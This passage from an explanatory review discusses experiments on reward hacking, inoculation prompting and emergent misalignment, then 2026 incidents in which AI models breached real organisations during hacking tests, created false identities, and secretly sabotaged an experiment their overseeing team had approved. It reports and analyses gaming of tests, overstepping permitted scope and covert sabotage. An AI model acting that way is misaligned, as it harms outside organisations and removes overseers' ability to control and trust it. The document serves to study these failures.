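The result also suggests that hacking by itself does not make a model misbehave elsewhere, because if it did, permission to hack would not have helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. In their account, rewarding a model for cheating strengthens the other bad conduct too, unless the prompt gives a harmless explanation for the cheating. The educational dataset fits this account, since there too the same behaviour had a harmless explanation.

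Anthropic's team also tried ordinary safety training after the model had learned to hack. Misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The team also fine-tuned the model on finished episodes whose prompts they had rewritten to permit hacking, and reported that this did not prevent misalignment either. The inoculation prompt apparently has to be present while the model is producing the episodes it learns from.

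Dubiński and colleagues examined this difference with small fine-tuning experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then put the same prompt before unrelated test questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's answers and 11.6% of the time when trained on its own. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written-out reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although the answers without reasoning also came from a different procedure. Anthropic's recipe used both the model's own answers and its reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

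Anthropic measured the 75 to 90% reduction without the inoculation prompt, so some of the remaining misalignment may be conditional on that prompt or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and it then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a prompt in the training format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs, but repeating the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also led the model to call itself Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

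### Replications with other recipes

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect its models or production environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, therefore repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models and their own environments. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI. When the system prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack anyway under most training settings.

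Broader misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the misalignment rates from six tests. Among the runs with hacks in the prompt, the highest average was 6.4%, and the largest GPT-OSS model barely changed. Synthetic documents led to higher averages in the smaller Olmo model, up to 12.8%, but the GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from documents alone.

The 12.8% average across the six tests came mostly from one, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so in 65% of episodes, while its average rate on the other five tests was about 2.4%. Readers could easily mistake the overall average for evidence of a general tendency to misbehave.

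Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, and the highest rates on two of the tests came from models whose training prompts encouraged hacking. This is the opposite of Anthropic's result, but Golechha and colleagues trained one small model only once with each prompt. Most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide, so the disagreement may be due to chance.

Jose and Stastny did find a clear benefit from inoculation. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that no honest solution could pass. They trained five copies with a description of the hacks, five more with both the description and inoculation, and others in a version of the environment without loopholes. They combined an automated audit for eight kinds of misbehaviour with two tests of extreme conduct, including the test with the colleague. Without inoculation,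 copies became more misaligned as they learned to hack. Inoculated copies scored about the same as copies that had never learned to hack.

By the end of training, hackers in the ordinary runs were hacking in nearly every episode, so their hacking rates could not explain differences in their misalignment. Jose and Stastny used this in a second experiment. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. This training replaced the permission to hack that had been given in the prompt. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. If a model's opinion of hacking determined what else it learned from hacking, this training should have worked as inoculation.

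Training on the documents increased misalignment. Four copies trained on them and then taught to hack had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five copies that had neither documents nor inoculation. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the probability that the four highest scores would all fall in the documents group by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. Jose and Stastny think that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Documents did succeed in creating a new association. A model trained on documents that described reward hackers as judging ethical questions by consequences began to judge them that way more often once it learned to hack.

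These results come from one model and one environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have had the intended effect. Still, they are evidence against the simplest account, in which a model misbehaves broadly because it regards hacking as wrong and itself as a wrongdoer. At the least, a model's statements about hacking poorly predict how training on hacking will change it.

Another 2026 experiment used neither the hints nor the documents. The researchers trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model by reinforcement learning alone, in varied programming environments. The models discovered the hacks on their own and also used them in some new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, yet its failure rates on Anthropic's six tests of broader misalignment were about zero. Kimi occasionally failed one of the tests, but it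 had also done so before the training.

The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by forbidding reward hacking in the strongest terms while continuing to reward it. The models soon went back to hacking, but their results on the other tests barely changed. This suggests that disobedience alone is not enough to cause broader misalignment, so removing it may not fully explain why inoculation works. In the British experiment, the ordinary prompt told the models not to hack, so a model that learned to hack also learned to ignore an instruction, and permission to hack would remove that lesson.

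| Experiment | Models | How they learned of the hacks | Broader misalignment | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic's own | Prompt or documents | Strong | 75 to 90% lower |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Uneven | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Clear | Close to models that never hacked |
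| Reinforcement learning alone, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Discovery during training | About zero | Not tested |

### Explanations for the different results

The experiments in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Correlations across models have the same weakness, and this comparison has only four cases.

Inherent immunity to broad misalignment probably does not fully explain the results for Kimi and GPT-OSS, because both became broadly misaligned when the same researchers fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. Reinforcement learning on their own attempts may still affect them differently than training to imitate someone else's answers. Their developers had also already trained them extensively, and part of that training may have separated hacking from other misconduct.

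Describing the hacks in advance might matter because it presents them as one kind of behaviour, with a name and a bad reputation. A model that discovers a hack while trying to pass a test may learn only that hack. This would explain why reinforcement learning alone produced little besides hacking, but not why hints in the prompt led to clear misalignment in Llama and hardly any in GPT-OSS.

The variety of hacks is another possible explanation. The British environments had three hacks that worked on any problem, while the models trained by reinforcement learning alone needed many different ones. The researchers who trained these models suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat, but acknowledge that the training may have been too short or too concentrated on programming. Adding descriptions to the same environments, with the same model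 and amount of training, could test the role of the descriptions. This would require several runs, since the two Olmo runs with the same documents and settings differed by 26 percentage points in how often the model framed the colleague.

Teaching models to hack may also produce emergent misalignment less often than the published experiments suggest. A commenter on the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS mentioned several earlier attempts that failed and were never published.

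### A mechanism hidden by mixed recipes

Suppose that somebody tests six models without knowing how their developers trained them. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Inoculation in training | Hacking | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10% | 5% |
| B | No | 20% | 10% |
| C | No | 30% | 15% |
| D | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| E | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| F | Yes | 60% | 0% |

In models A, B and C, each percentage point of hacking raises misalignment by half a point. Training model C to hack in 10% of episodes instead of 30% would therefore lower its misalignment from 15% to 5%. In models D, E and F, inoculation has completely removed this effect, so the same reduction in hacking would not change misalignment. Their higher hacking rates are realistic, because a prompt that permits hacking tends to make a model learn to hack sooner.

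Across all six models, hacking and misalignment correlate at −0.59. The formula that splits a correlation into two parts shows why, with the recipe in place of the laboratory. The average rates of hacking and misalignment are 20% and 10% without inoculation, and 50% and 0% with it, so the correlation between the two recipes is −1. Within recipes it is 0.71. Most of the variance lies between the recipes, which gives the two parts weights of 0.76 and 0.24, and

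0.76 × (−1) + 0.24 × 0.71 ≈ −0.59.

Encouraging model C to hack more would make it more misaligned. A researcher who saw only the six pairs of rates might instead conclude that hacking is harmless or even protects against misalignment, and a company might act on that conclusion.

The correlation depends as much on how often the inoculated models hack as on the mechanism. If D, E and F hacked in 10%, 20% and 30% of episodes, as A, B and C do, the correlation over all six would be 0.35, even though the mechanism would be just as strong in A, B and C and still absent in the rest. A missing or negative correlation across models therefore does not refute a mechanism within some of them. To refute it in model C, one would have to reduce C's hacking and find that its misalignment stays the same.

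Knowing the recipes would solve the problem in this example by letting researchers analyse the two groups separately. Adjusting only for an average difference between the groups would help less, because it would give both the same slope, a quarter of a point of misalignment per point of hacking, which is wrong for every model in the table. The analysis has to let the effect of hacking differ between recipes, which statisticians call an interaction.

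### Training on beneficial behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can spread in a model, as bad behaviour can from a narrow fault. They wrote conversations in which a good answer requires traits such as truthfulness, fairness or caution, and graded the answers on those traits. One copy of a model did 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and 95% on a standard mixture. A comparison copy trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing.

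The copy with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpful conduct, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and that copy improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some far from medicine. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Its gain on the questions Betley's team had used to detect emergent misalignment was small and could have been due to chance.

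Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control similar to the educational dataset. They kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original reward produced significant gains on seven. The broader improvement therefore came mainly from the reward, not from reading about difficult situations.

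The results only partly rule out some other explanations. The trained copy refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison copy, and a refusal often counts as safe. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at prompts that both copies answered. It also gained 7.1 percentage points on a software engineering test, so greater capability may explain part of the improvement. The error bars describe variation among test samples, so they do not show how much a second training run would have differed.

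The same study compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests, and the results were very different from those of the training experiment. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. This was above the range produced by random shuffling (−0.019 to 0.029), so Jagadeesh and colleagues took it as a sign of some common tendency. But from these correlations alone, one would have expected training for better behaviour on one test to do little for most of the others.

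The correlations may be weak partly because the models were trained differently. OpenAI presumably worked on different failures in different models, which would weaken the correlations even if all the models shared a common process. The 13 models also come from one company, so they may differ less than a broader selection would, and noise in the tests lowers any correlation. Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 came from nine developers' models and a single judge. The contrast between a weak correlation across models and a broad effect of training shows that the two can differ in size, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden mechanism.

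Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one with the beneficial training and one that had received no reinforcement learning. Both learned to do so, and their scores on a health test fell by 0.31 and 0.35. On general questions about alignment, however, the score fell by 0.07 in the model with beneficial training and by 0.46 in the other. How far a narrow fault spreads therefore depends on earlier training as well as on the training that introduces the fault. The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because any long reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

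### The process inside and the models on the market

All of these experiments changed a model's training, and they show that a certain kind of training, under a certain recipe, raises or lowers the rates of several failures in one model. They do not establish that one failure causes another, since the training may teach both, and they do not identify the process in the finished model that produces the effect.

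In 2025, an OpenAI team found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic personas. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, pushing the activity along those directions made the model misbehave on a wide range of tasks. This is good evidence that a persona-like process can produce emergent misalignment after training on a narrow fault. It is less clear that the same process operates in a model that learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The Olmo model that framed its colleague in 65% of episodes but did little else wrong may have learned something narrower, such as taking whatever action benefits it in a scenario with an obvious prize.

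Researchers could suppress the persona directions in such a model and measure hacking and framing again. If both fell, the persona would count as a shared mechanism. If framing fell but hacking continued, the persona would explain the spread of bad behaviour but not the hacking. This second outcome seems possible, because inoculated models hack without showing much of the other bad behaviour.

It is unclear whether commercial models share any of these processes. Anthropic has said that it has begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude, and other companies may or may not do something similar. A sample of commercial models could therefore include both kinds of model from the invented table, with no label to distinguish them. Separate training incentives for hacking and for other misconduct could add further correlations.

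Open models allow a more direct comparison. Researchers could teach models from many families the same hacks, with and without inoculation, and estimate the effect on misalignment in each family separately. The variation between families would then be more informative than the average effect. If hacking raised misalignment in nine families out of ten, a company could reasonably expect the same in its next model, but if it did so in only five, the company would have little basis for predicting either outcome.

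Conditional misalignment makes even the measurement of misalignment uncertain for closed models. A model may behave well on every standard test but misbehave when a prompt resembles something from its training. The developer can look for such cues in the training data, but an outside evaluator has to guess them.

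## Security-test breaches by several laboratories' models in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The incidents have an obvious common cause, since one company, Irregular of Tel Aviv, supplied the test environments in all four cases. Their similarity could suggest that today's frontier models share a disposition to overstep the limits of a task, but that infers a process inside each model from a pattern across four laboratories.

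### Four disclosures and one testing company

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models breached three organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

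OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular that had the same fault. A day later Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar breach, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

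| Developer | Disclosed | When the breaches happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, 9 September | From January | Four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | "Recent" | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | Not stated | One company |
| Google | 18 September | May | Three companies |

The laboratories had more in common than their contractor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, whose fictional target company happened to have the same name as a real internet domain. Models from several developers mistook the real site for the target. Irregular wrote in August that the cases disclosed by then were "not materially separate incidents". One of Gemini's breaches also involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one.

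Two of Anthropic's three July incidents arose in scenarios without the name clash, but those scenarios had the same open connection and the same false statement in the prompt. As evidence about models in general, the four disclosures are closer to a single observation from one faulty set of tests than to four independent observations.

### What the shared test leaves unexplained

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But Irregular reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs of the scenario with the name clash, so something about the model or the course of a particular run must also have contributed to the breaches.

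Models also took unsanctioned actions in tests that did not involve Irregular. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions in its own tests. These cases are evidence that the contractor was not the whole explanation, but the different organisations' tests may still have shared a design fault. Both AISI and Irregular ran the models without the usual safeguards against misuse, and neither told them to leave outside systems alone.

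Similar training is another possible explanation, as it was for correlated failure rates. Developers may all reward models for persisting with hard security tasks, and a model that has learned to keep trying may also keep trying outside the permitted network. Checking this would require knowing how all four developers trained their models. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of the worst incident and found no single root cause. The faulty reasoning in that incident did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, at least for Claude.

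Closer scrutiny can explain why the disclosures came so close together. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Irregular notified all the affected laboratories in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The breaches go back to January, so the late-summer cluster largely reflects when they were discovered and announced.

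Google said it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked. Other developers may also have chosen not to announce cases, so their silence is poor evidence that their models did nothing similar.

### Experiments on the recorded runs

There would be evidence of a disposition inside the models if the same model overstepped in many settings, or if changing some process inside it changed how often it overstepped. Anthropic came closest to testing this. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September, after rerunning parts of the recorded episodes.

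In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then restarted the run from a point shortly before the harmful plan took shape and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. This is a good reason to doubt that the model's stated belief was driving its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely.

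In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum, its tendency to continue what it is already doing, also biased how it read the evidence. If so, one process contributed to two failures, biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic found the same momentum in the other two July incidents.

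However, similar incidents came about in different ways, even among one developer's models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

The reruns are imperfect evidence because AI graders classified most of the results and each rerun began partway through an episode, with the model's earlier misconduct still visible to it. But they do show that a single outcome is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Anthropic's third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign in July. In most of the later reruns, the same model continued. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to TelecomTalk's *Google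 Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, and Google reportedly did not regard the cases as misalignment because Gemini had stopped. Without reruns, nobody can tell how reliably Gemini would stop.

### Tests without a breach

Incident reports record failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of comparable tests, including those in which nothing happened. That number is mostly missing for these breaches.

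In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. The review included every run in which Claude could have had internet access, and many of these involved other tests. In August, Anthropic found a seventh breaching run among transcripts that the July review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The seven breaches amount to about one in 69 million transcripts, a much lower rate because the wider search included many records unrelated to hacking. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but does not give separate rates for each model.

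Comparing models requires knowing how many times each ran the same scenario with the connection open. Opus 4.7 breached the same organisation in four runs, which would be a failure rate of 50% if it attempted that scenario eight times, but 0.1% if it attempted it 4,000 times.

Counting the laboratories that had an incident is even less informative. Suppose every developer's model breaches a real system in one run out of 1,000. If four developers each do 3,000 runs, the chance that all four see at least one breach is 82%. With 300 runs each, it is 0.5%. The models are equally risky in both cases, so incidents at all four laboratories may mostly mean that all four tested a lot. Irregular says it usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

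### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* does give the total number of runs. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, such as creating false identities to win a software maintainer's trust. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

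The raw count makes Mythos 5 look 8.5 times as bad as Sol, but Mythos 5 also had more runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11 to 35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5 to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0 to 8%) | 0 |

If the runs were independent, a difference as large as that between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The other five models never overstepped, but this is limited evidence of a lower rate because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that oversteps in 21% of runs would have no oversteps in nine runs 12% of the time.

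The 19 actions are not independent observations. An agent that has created a false identity may use it several times for one plan, and each use counts as another action. AISI wrote that the actions "were not separate incidents" and that most came from a single sustained line of activity. Counting runs instead of actions removes some of this dependence.

Even the runs were not independent, because the agents shared the public internet. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on the software site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Suppose that six of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so because of what earlier agents had left behind. Without those six, the rates would be 3 in 37 for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 for Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

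One company's agent also influenced another's. OpenAI reported that Sol had reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Since AISI attributed all the remaining actions to Mythos 5, that agent was presumably a copy of Mythos 5. One model's failure thus made another's easier, which could correlate their failures without any similarity in their training or internal processes. Running each agent in a separate copy of the internet, or at least clearing away what it leaves behind, would prevent this.

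Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. If one model received more of these prompts than another, that could explain part of the difference between them. Faulty prompts could not explain all of the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

### Different models in one simulated workplace

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for misconduct by putting models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot into the same simulated workplaces, with no real systems involved. In one scenario, the model works for an AI laboratory whose team has decided to go ahead with an experiment despite the model's objection. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the model secretly changed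 the experiment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of its 20 runs (95% interval, 34 to 74%), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in one of its 20. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was far more common. Nine of the models each had 5 to 13 runs out of 20 in which they held up or altered the experiment without permission but told the team.

Every model faced the same scenario, so the scenario cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro resorted to secret sabotage and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. Both models come from the same developer, so the developer's identity is not a sufficient explanation either. Other possible explanations include differences in training data, rewards, size and capability.

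Testing models in one fixed setting also reveals little about why they resemble each other. If most of them interfere openly, they may share a disposition to do so, or the scenario may make interference look reasonable to almost any model. The breaches in Irregular's tests are ambiguous in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires varying the setting as well as the model.

Using the same scenario for every model does not necessarily make the comparison fair. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might have sabotaged the experiment if they had spent as long looking for the version most likely to provoke it. They therefore warned against ranking the models. Tuning alone does not explain the result, though, because the scenario was also tuned on Opus 4.5, which never secretly sabotaged the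 experiment.

In the same data, comparing models suggests a much stronger link between suspecting a test and secret sabotage than the runs of a single model support. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test more often than any other model, in 12 of 20 runs, and also committed secret sabotage most often. Within its runs, however, sabotage occurred in 7 of the 12 with a stated suspicion (58%) and in 4 of the 8 without one (50%). With so few runs, a moderate relation could have gone undetected, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

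### Varying the setting as well as the model

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The setting was the same, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic thinks updated training is the likely reason. In a separate test, it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. The models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

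Researchers could run the same simulation with models from the other developers, using several prompts, such as one that clearly lists the permitted systems and one that leaves the scope open. If the clear list nearly eliminated harmful actions in every model, the tests' wording would explain much of the similarity between the laboratories' incidents. If some models still attacked systems that the prompt had plainly forbidden, researchers would next examine those models' training.
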